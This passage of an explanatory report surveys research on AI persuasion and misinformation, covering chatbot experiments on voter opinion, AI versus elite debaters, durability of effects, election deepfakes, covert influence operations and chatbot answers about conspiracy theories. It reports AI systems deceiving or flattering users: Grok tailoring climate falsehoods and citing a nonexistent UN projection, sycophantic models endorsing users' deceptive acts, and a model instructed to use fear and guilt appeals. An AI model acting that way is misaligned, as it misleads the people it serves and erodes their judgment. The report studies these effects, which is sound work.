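*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's choice of candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preference moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who goes from 95 to 92 in favour of Trump will almost certainly still vote for him, so this result doesn't mean that 2 or 3% of voters changed sides.

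The effect was more than ten points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, and it was also much larger in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections than in the American presidential election. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper, Lin's team suggests that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. If so, chatbots might have more influence on unfamiliar subjects. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because in the conspiracy experiments chatbots moved belief about September 11 more than belief about Area 51.

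In Canada and Poland, the team also told some chatbots to argue without facts, and those chatbots were less persuasive. One reviewer objected that these instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, so the chatbots may have got worse at conversation in general. Even when told to be accurate, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that supported left-leaning ones.

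### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and a partly different team, tests whether skilled people can persuade as well as AI. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. Three of the experiments concerned opinions on ten British policy questions. People talked by text to an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

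The team went to great lengths to find good human persuaders. It held a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and kept the best 87. It also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives the average change in opinion, compared with people who had a chat about something unrelated to politics:

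| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people from a survey site | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

AI was 4.6 to 6.0 points more persuasive than the elite debaters, depending on how the team combined the experiments. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favor, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. When the team estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, none was exceptionally persuasive. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points.

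For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

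### Speed, length and the number of claims

The elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. Over six replies, that comes to about 320 words from a debater and 1,760 from the AI.

To test whether AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length, the team made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write only about 55 words. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. So within human limits on speed and length, AI was no more persuasive than the best people, at least with the models and instructions in this experiment. This counts against the idea that AI has found some secret of human psychology, but AI doesn't have to work within those limits outside an experiment.

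The team thinks AI is more persuasive than people because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. Once the team adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over people.

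But the number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive each side was. Judging by the coaching figures, debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five after it. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. If multiplying the number of claims had the same effect here as it seemed to have between the slowed and unrestricted AI, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about three and a half points. People may therefore persuade more per claim than AI does. The slowed and unrestricted AI also differed in more than their claims, because people talking to the slowed one had to wait a minute and a half for every short message.

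Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also give a reason for doubt. They tested the instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, which told the model to concentrate on facts, and found no overall benefit. With these instructions, the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Without them, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for instance by calling their representative, and conversations with more of this changed opinions more. Prominent sources and numbers made no difference. But the researchers rated how prominent the evidence was and did not count the claims, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

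### Advertisements, donations and manipulation

Chen, Kalla and Le compared AI with ordinary campaigning. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the policy with one of four AI models. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier study, which fell to 5.9 when they adjusted it for differences between the samples.

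An experiment with earlier models found no significant difference between AI and human campaign messages, so the newer models may well be more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models did best and xAI's Grok 4 did worst in both the August experiment and a second one in November. But a seven-turn conversation takes much longer than a short video, and Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only immediately afterwards. To choose which to pay for, a campaign would need to know the effect per minute of attention or per pound spent.

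*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money away, not just change their survey answers. In its fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating is real behaviour, but very little money was at stake, and the canvassers were typing to strangers when much of their experience was in person.

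Google DeepMind studied a different danger, that a chatbot might persuade people by undermining their ability to reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Some people talked to a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive, and a comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

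In conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's, yet the two models had about the same influence on people's beliefs and actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with smaller changes in belief, although the model may have used them more on people who were resisting. How often a model uses manipulative techniques is therefore a poor predictor of how many people it will persuade.

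The results also varied by subject, with AI's advantage over the cards greatest on investments and smallest on health. On health, the model that wasn't told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference. Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones on nearly every measure. For example, they were more willing to sign petitions and give up money over policy, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. Nearly all the other AI persuasion experiments discussed here took place in rich Western countries, so their figures may be a poor guide to the rest of the world.

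### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the team that had compared AI with debaters and canvassers invited everyone back. In all, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments answered the same questions again, typically ten months after their conversation:

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | Plausible range for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
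| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's effect had shrunk by 85%, and its lead over people had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The team had preregistered the main experiments but not this analysis. However, it used the same statistical methods, and people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

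We can't conclude that AI's influence lasts longer than a person's. About a seventh of AI's effect remained, compared with a twentieth of people's, but the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that a quarter could have remained in both cases. We can say with more confidence that AI's effect did not fade faster than people's. The team had thought it might, because people who receive long messages at high speed have less chance to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

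The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, people received a new £1 bonus and the same choice about donating it. Neither those who had talked to AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave measurably more than the comparison group.

Earlier studies found that more of the effect survived, but they checked sooner. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Lin's American experiment, about 34% remained after 41 days. These figures are compatible with the later one if opinions fade quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose that 40% of an effect survived each month. After ten months the share left would be:

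0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

A 13-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, far below the 1.9 points the team found. So whatever effect remains after the first month seems to fade much more slowly. Perhaps most people return to their old opinion within weeks and a few keep the new one. An average of 1.9 points could mean everybody moved by about two points, or one person in ten moved by 19. However, the studies used different models and issues, so combining their results into a single curve is risky.

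Lin's effect had lost two thirds of its size by 41 days, whereas in the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, the fall in belief had hardly faded after two months. Timing can't explain this difference, because Lin's follow-up came sooner. Part of the reason may be that the conspiracy conversations dealt with factual questions. Someone who believes that the towers could not have collapsed without explosives, and then learns how heat weakens steel, has an answer he can remember whenever the subject comes up. An opinion on a tax or a candidate depends on many considerations, and news and other people's arguments keep adding new ones. No experiment has tested this explanation by following both kinds of belief under the same conditions.

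Some of the immediate effect may also not have been a change of opinion. People who have just read 1,700 words in favour of a policy may rate it higher because the arguments are fresh or because they think the researchers expect it. The team replies that people who were only being polite would not still give different answers months later. That is a good defence of the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show whether the 11 points that faded were ever a change of opinion.

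### What a paid conversation leaves out

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for it, about £12 an hour in the comparison with debaters. They had to reply at least twice, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. In ordinary life, people can close the window when a chatbot starts to argue about taxes. We don't know how many would stay for 14 minutes, or whether those who stayed would be the people a campaign most wants to reach.

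Some evidence suggests that people don't find these conversations a chore. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns and still collect their full fee, but they continued for seven on average. However, they had already set aside time for a survey. One reviewer of Lin's paper similarly suggested that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, which could have put them on their guard and reduced the effect rather than exaggerated it.

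Advertisements suggest how much survey experiments could exaggerate persuasion. A single video changed support for the college policy by 13.5 percentage points when people watched it in a survey, while Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one point. The two figures measure different things, and a vote for president is harder to change than an opinion on college fees, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat 14 points in a survey as 14 points in an election. In Velez's experiment, a chatbot that brought up basic income during ordinary tasks had about a tenth of the effect of a conversation devoted to the subject.

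Outside the laboratory, people also hear from the other side. If both parties in an election used equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence might cancel out. None of these experiments had two AIs compete for the same person over several weeks, and none tested daily use of the same chatbot. The 1.9 points come from people who usually had one conversation on an issue. Another conversation each month might restore what had faded, or people might get tired of the arguments and stop listening.

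Finally, the human persuaders were strangers who had to type every word, since the team had disabled copying and pasting. Nobody has compared an AI with a friend who has known Marta for years, sends her a link to a moon-hoax video and can raise it again at dinner.

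## What has generative AI done to false belief outside the laboratory?

Generative AI could spread false beliefs in two main ways. People who want to deceive others could use it to make more false content or to make that content more convincing. People who already suspect something could also ask a chatbot about it and get an answer that agrees with them. Most warnings before the 2024 elections were about false content, but researchers who later studied those elections found few AI fakes and no sign that they had changed many votes. There is less evidence about chatbots. Most of them dispute conspiracy theories when asked, though some adjust their answers to suit the user. None of this research measured whether more people now believe conspiracy theories.

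### Why more false content might not matter much

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Their argument resembles the demand-side explanation of who watches extremist videos. They argue that extra misinformation matters only if people can't already find as much as they want. There is plenty online, most of it free, and the average internet user reads very little of it. The few who read a lot have the same access as everyone else, but they are more partisan or more distrustful of institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. People also have limited time, so a thousand new articles about the moon landings would mostly compete with the old ones for the same readers.

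They expected better fakes to make little difference either. Photoshop has long let people make convincing false pictures, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, where they wouldn't see the fakes. AI can also help journalists improve reliable news. Because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, the authors estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news for both to gain the same number of readings. Suppose people read 50 reliable articles for every false one. If AI makes reliable articles 10% more appealing, people read five more of them. False articles would have to become 500% more appealing to gain five readings.

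That is a fair way to compare how much true and false material people read, but it doesn't measure harm well. If a man refuses a vaccination after reading one more article about microchips in vaccines, his neighbour reading a better-written story about the budget doesn't offset that harm.

The third fear was that AI would tailor falsehoods to each reader. Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that AI makes a message easier to write but no easier to put in front of the right person, and that tailored political advertising has small effects at best. Hackenburg's experiments later supported them on tailoring. Simon and colleagues also wrote that nobody had shown AI would be more persuasive, but by 2026 it had beaten champion debaters. Their case now depends mainly on reach, because a conversation with AI can't persuade people who never have it.

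### The elections of 2024

Two of the three authors returned to the subject after a year in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, collected counts of AI content from several countries:

| Where | What people counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
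| EU and French elections | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% were deepfakes |
| United States | Misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Facebook and Meta's other platforms | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified during elections | Under 1% |

Most of the other falsehoods used old methods, such as real pictures with false captions, or came straight from politicians. "We didn't need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections," said Ritu Kapur, an Indian media entrepreneur. Indian campaigns used a lot of AI, but often to translate speeches in a country with more than 22 languages.

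The fake that came closest to a conspiracy theory appeared in Slovakia in 2023. Two days before the parliamentary election, an audio clip went viral that seemed to show the pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud. His pro-Russian rival won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia probably explain both the result and the clip's popularity. That is plausible, but nobody measured how many people believed the clip or changed their vote because of it.

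In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case from 2024 in a database kept by the magazine Wired. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters so that the government couldn't identify and punish them. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

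One of the best-known fakes was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. A human impersonator could have made it for a little more. The saving hardly matters for one recording, but it would matter to someone who wanted 10,000 different ones and could get people to listen to them.

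PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks: that immigrants were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief. But Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, thought the deepfakes had been fairly effective at stirring up hostility between parties. A fake can do that without fooling anyone. For example, a candidate's opponents may share an obviously fake picture of him in prison uniform because they enjoy it.

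*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, because hiding it could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. It disputes the idea that quality, cost and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes, and argues that social context strongly affects which ones catch on. If so, researchers who look only for fakes that deceive people will miss some of the effects of AI content. Those effects could include hostility towards a political party, which is different from belief in a conspiracy.

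### Covert influence campaigns

Governments and firms for hire also use AI in propaganda campaigns that hide who is behind them. OpenAI regularly reports on campaigns that have used its models. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped such groups write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a way that seemed credible. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills. The company found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

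A Russian campaign was more successful. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre employed local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

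The campaign's story that spread furthest began with an email. The operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish report picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. A fact-checker who asked whether the event had happened would have found that it had, because the deception was about who had arranged it.

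Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, the highest rating OpenAI has given. But the scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not how many people it persuades. AI also did little of the work. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for some events they had nothing to do with.

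AI seems to have helped an Iranian campaign more. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their English and their pitches to editors, and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though we don't know how many of them saw the articles. The operators also generated social media comments in batches, but these got few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce convincing articles a few years ago.

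These cases mostly support the argument that distribution is the main obstacle. Across the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed, the ones that placed stories in real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. But they also show a weakness in it. Simon, Altay and Mercier assumed that AI would not make it easier to reach people, yet an editor who would have rejected clumsy English may publish a fluent article. Better writing can therefore sometimes improve distribution as well. (It wasn't needed everywhere, since one of the fake journalists posted in a section of the website Daily Kos that staff don't review before publication.)

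OpenAI can report only the campaigns that use its models and that it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a group that OpenAI had caught the year before with an operation that Anthropic had exposed, so banning a group from one company's models doesn't stop it from using another's. A group that ran an open model on its own computers might escape both companies. The most careful groups are probably the least likely to appear in these reports.

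### What finding little can and can't tell us

Experiments have shown that ordinary political advertising has little effect. Besides the experiment by Allcott's team, Simon and Altay cite one in which a campaign aimed an average of 754 advertisements at each of 1.7 million American voters over eight months, with minimal effects. Because these experiments had comparison groups, we know roughly how large an effect they could have missed. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI fakes during an election, so we have no similar estimate of how large their effect could be.

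The counts also depend on whether fact-checkers can recognize AI. Suppose 1,000 false posts go viral during a campaign. AI made the pictures in ten of them and wrote the text of 200 others, but fact-checkers can recognize only the pictures. They will report that 1% of the falsehoods involved AI, when the true figure is 21%. Even if we knew the true figure, we wouldn't know how much AI added, because people might have written those 200 posts by hand.

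Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as gaps between the polls and the results. Such a gap would show the effect of a fake that appeared two days before the vote, as in Slovakia. But voters who changed their minds in September because of a deepfake would tell pollsters their new preference in October, so the polls would match the result.

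Their broader, more careful conclusion is that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones, and they call for much better data. I think that is about right for deepfakes in 2024, since fakes that hardly anyone saw can't have changed many votes. It is less secure for AI-written text, which is harder to spot. We also can't infer much from it about conspiracy belief, which the election studies didn't measure, or about 2026, when the models are much more persuasive.

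### Why demand matters more when people use chatbots

If people watch conspiracy videos because they already want them, making more videos should change little, but we have more reason to worry about chatbots. A propagandist has to find an audience and hold its attention, while a person who asks a chatbot about a suspicion has chosen the subject and will probably read the reply. This mostly removes the obstacles that Simon, Altay and Mercier rely on. Their 2023 article did not examine this possibility in detail. It set aside the mistakes chatbots make when answering questions, and called the idea of chatbots forming relationships with people and then misinforming them "entirely speculative".

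People also may not already be able to find all the misinformation they want when their question is a personal one. Suppose Marta notices that a shadow in one photograph from the moon seems to point the wrong way. There may be no video about that photograph, and a chatbot, unlike a video, can respond when she says that its explanation doesn't convince her. It might support the hoax theory by praising her sharp eye and pointing out two more odd shadows, or it might correct her by explaining how uneven ground distorts shadows. She might never have found either response elsewhere.

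People ask chatbots about conspiracy theories because they are already interested in them, but the chatbot's answer determines whether they come away more or less suspicious. The experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) showed that a chatbot can promote a theory when researchers tell it to. For most users, what a chatbot does without being told which side to take matters more.

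We know little about how many people talk to chatbots about conspiracy theories. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people said they used generative AI for news and information about politics, and 27% said they trusted it for that purpose. Many more people use chatbots now, so the 7% is probably too low. It also includes people who only ask practical questions, such as when the polls close, so it doesn't show how many ask about conspiracy theories. AI companies could get a better estimate by counting such questions in their own records.

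### How chatbots answer questions about conspiracy theories

In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, posing as someone casually curious (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). Some questions were neutral, such as why people think the attempt to assassinate Trump was staged, while others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The researchers then classified each answer by hand.

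The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73% of their answers to neutral questions and 78% of their answers to leading questions, which took the theory for granted. So leading questions did not make them more likely to agree with the theory. Not all of the remaining answers promoted the theories. Google's Gemini, for example, declined to answer 36 questions, mostly about politics, and suggested a Google search instead.

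Grok, the chatbot built into X, was the worst of the seven, especially in a "Fun Mode" that X has since removed from its menu. When FitzGerald's team asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Fun Mode replied with a joke that where there's smoke there could be fire, or just somebody burning toast. When they asked about September 11, Grok replied that it had debunked the theory, then listed websites that promote it. People who want to look into the theory themselves might find the list more useful than the debunking.

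The answers also depended on the theory. The chatbots firmly rejected conspiracy claims about September 11, Barack Obama's birthplace and chemtrails. They were less firm about recent claims, such as the claim that Trump had staged the attempt on his life. On Kennedy's assassination, they often presented several possibilities and took no position. FitzGerald's team worries that this could draw people towards other theories, though it acknowledges that questions about the assassination remain open. It also argues that companies can't keep up by adding safeguards for one theory at a time. Answers about new theories may be the most important to get right, since people haven't yet heard the arguments against them.

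This audit asked each question once and did not continue the conversation, whereas a believer might push back for an hour. The models it tested are also two years old, which is a long time in chatbot development.

A later test found that some chatbots change their answers depending on what users say they believe. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) describes how Global Witness, a campaign group, invented two users who introduced themselves before asking about climate change. "April Peters" said she liked scientists and trusted mainstream media. "Harry Smith" said he disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and didn't believe that COVID-19 was real.

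All three chatbots in the test gave April reasonable answers, and Meta's gave Harry similar ones. ChatGPT told Harry that human-caused climate change was the scientific consensus, but added some climate sceptics to its list of people to follow, with warnings about them. Grok's answers changed the most. It told Harry that the climate crisis was uncertain, and that a United Nations agency had projected a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030 under net zero policies. The researchers couldn't find any such projection.

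Harry had said nothing about the climate, so Grok seems to have inferred what he would like to hear from his views on vaccines, much as a recommendation system infers that someone who watches one kind of conspiracy video will want another. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier thought that chatbots knew too little about their users to tailor messages well, and that this was a severe limit. But users can supply that information, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations will gather more. This was a small test, though, by an organization that campaigns on climate change, and most people don't begin a conversation by listing their beliefs.

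Larger tests measure how often chatbots get the news wrong, which isn't quite the same thing. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about false claims that are spreading online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found chatbots repeating such claims twice as often in 2025 as a year before. This was partly because companies had made them decline fewer questions, and partly because they could now search the web, where they found the false claims. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, which they repeated more than 28% of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a study of four leading chatbots by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained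 at least one factual error.

In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), popular chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above some search engines' results were less reliable, and people see those without choosing to consult a chatbot. A chatbot's country of origin may matter too. Mediaweek (2026) reports a NewsGuard test in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time. These tests used different questions, so we can't tell from them whether chatbots improved during 2026.

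When chatbots give accurate answers, they may well reduce conspiracy belief. The chatbot in *Just the Facts* reduced it even when its answers weren't meant to persuade, and such answers are fairly close to what a good chatbot gives when asked about a conspiracy theory. If most chatbots answer as they did in FitzGerald's audit, ordinary use could be correcting more people than it misleads. Nobody has tested this by tracking the beliefs of people who ask such questions on their own.

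### Chatbots that agree with their users

People may not choose the chatbot that corrects them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on its effects. In these, 3,285 Americans had short conversations with a chatbot, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, and others to one instructed to challenge them. A comparison group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

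People became more extreme and more certain in their views after talking to the agreeable chatbot, and less so after talking to the challenging one. Participants also liked the agreeable chatbot more and chose it when they could. They considered it unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only praised or disagreed with the user (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The effect on people's views came mainly from one-sided facts, while the praise made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that gives Marta only the facts that favour a hoax could therefore strengthen her belief even if she finds flattery irritating. If it also flatters her, she may return to it.

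The experiments measured attitudes on familiar political issues, not conspiracy belief, and the chatbots were agreeable because the researchers had told them to be. But models often side with their users without such instructions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deceiving someone or breaking the law. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a personal conflict or to repair it.

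Those were questions of personal judgment, on which a chatbot usually gets only one side's account. A chatbot that sides with Marta in a quarrel with her brother might still tell her that astronauts walked on the moon, because the landings are well documented. FitzGerald's results suggest that most chatbots would. Sycophancy may therefore strengthen suspicions that nobody has investigated, such as that Marta's employer is secretly reading her messages, more than it strengthens belief in famous conspiracy theories.

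Simon and Altay doubt that agreeable chatbots will isolate people from other opinions, because people still hear opposing views from the news and from those around them. Developers are also trying to train sycophancy out of their models, though Simon and Altay admit that companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots people enjoy. They point out that long-term romantic partners seldom persuade each other to change their political views, and ask why a chatbot should do better.

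The comparison with partners is a good argument against conversion but a weaker one against reinforcement. Couples often have similar politics because people choose partners who agree with them, and users may choose chatbots in the same way. Simon and Altay accept that a chatbot that matches its user's views could reinforce them, and say that this already happens among friends and family. Unlike friends, a chatbot doesn't get tired of discussing the moon landings, but whether that gives it more influence is unknown.

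People's ability to choose a chatbot also matters when interpreting the evidence about corrections. In experiments, researchers decide whether a person gets a chatbot that agrees or one that argues, but elsewhere someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answer about vaccines can ask Grok, just as a viewer can pick another YouTube channel. If suspicious people tend to choose a chatbot that agrees with them, chatbots could correct the average user and still make the most committed believers more certain.

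### Delusions

Journalists have reported cases in which chatbots reinforced people's delusions. This is a different problem from belief in conspiracy theories, although the two are often mentioned together. A clinical delusion is a fixed false belief that is a symptom of an illness such as psychosis. Few other people share it, and it is often about the person who has it, who may believe, for example, that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radiator. Conspiracy theories are usually about public events, and millions of healthy people believe them.

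The evidence about delusions is also much thinner. Cheng (2025), an earlier version of the study on sycophancy, described the media reports as isolated. A transcript can show that a chatbot told someone his delusion was true, but not whether he would have become ill without the chatbot. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 20 in every 100,000 develop a psychotic illness each year. Then 20,000 users would become ill each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to one about their delusions. To find out whether chatbots cause or worsen any of these illnesses, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users.

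Even if chatbots cause no new illness, a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could delay treatment or encourage someone to act on the delusion. We also can't assume that arguing against the delusion would help, because the experiments in which chatbots weakened conspiracy beliefs were done with members of the public, not patients with psychosis.

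## How much extra harm from AI persuasion should we expect?

AI persuasion will probably do the average person little extra harm, as long as chatbots keep answering questions about conspiracy theories roughly as they do now. AI can change the mind of someone who talks to it, but few people are likely to have a long conversation with an AI that promotes a conspiracy theory, and much of the effect may fade. Average belief in conspiracy theories could even fall if more people hear corrections. Expected harm is higher if the owner of a widely used assistant steers its answers, because that owner already has the audience that propagandists lack. Nobody has measured the extra harm directly, so any estimate must combine the persuasion experiments with what researchers have learned about audiences from recommendation systems.

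### What carries over from recommendation systems

People have limited attention for chatbots, just as they do for videos. Almost anyone could have watched extremist channels on YouTube in 2020, yet 0.6% of the people in the browsing study accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. AI can write a million messages about the moon landings, but people have no more time to read them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than change them, and that most people will keep reading little political news.

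Like recommendation algorithms, chatbots will probably discuss conspiracy theories mostly with people who are already interested in them, such as someone who asks whether NASA faked the moon landings. It will probably also remain harder to change people's beliefs than to show them content. When researchers steered YouTube towards news, the share of news in what people watched roughly quadrupled, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

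But a chatbot can respond to a person's objections, which a feed can't. If Marta thinks a video's point about shadows is silly, she closes the video. A chatbot can ask what does bother her about the photographs and argue about that instead. Conversations have also had larger measured effects. Most feed experiments found almost no change in political attitudes after weeks or months, while *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by ten points or more. Part of this gap comes from how the studies were designed. The feed experiments changed some of the posts people saw, across many subjects, whereas the chatbots argued about one subject and researchers asked people about it minutes later.

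The owner of a chatbot can also change what it tells every user by rewriting its instructions, while the owner of a recommendation system can promote only claims that somebody has already posted.

Someone can therefore think that fears about social media were overblown and still take AI persuasion seriously. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign has enough staff to befriend every voter. A company could, however, give each customer an AI companion to talk to for months. The companion wouldn't need to argue better than a charismatic person, and its effect wouldn't need to be permanent if people kept coming back before it wore off. It could also do harm without anyone intending it. Users can easily say whether they liked an answer but often can't tell whether it was right, so a company that trains a chatbot on their ratings may end up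 with one that tells them what they want to hear.

Another reason to doubt that AI will become overwhelmingly persuasive is that people have always lived among others who wanted to manipulate them, so it would be surprising if a stranger could easily overturn their important beliefs in one short conversation. This argument is weaker for an AI assistant that someone has used every day for two years.

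### Mild messages that many people see

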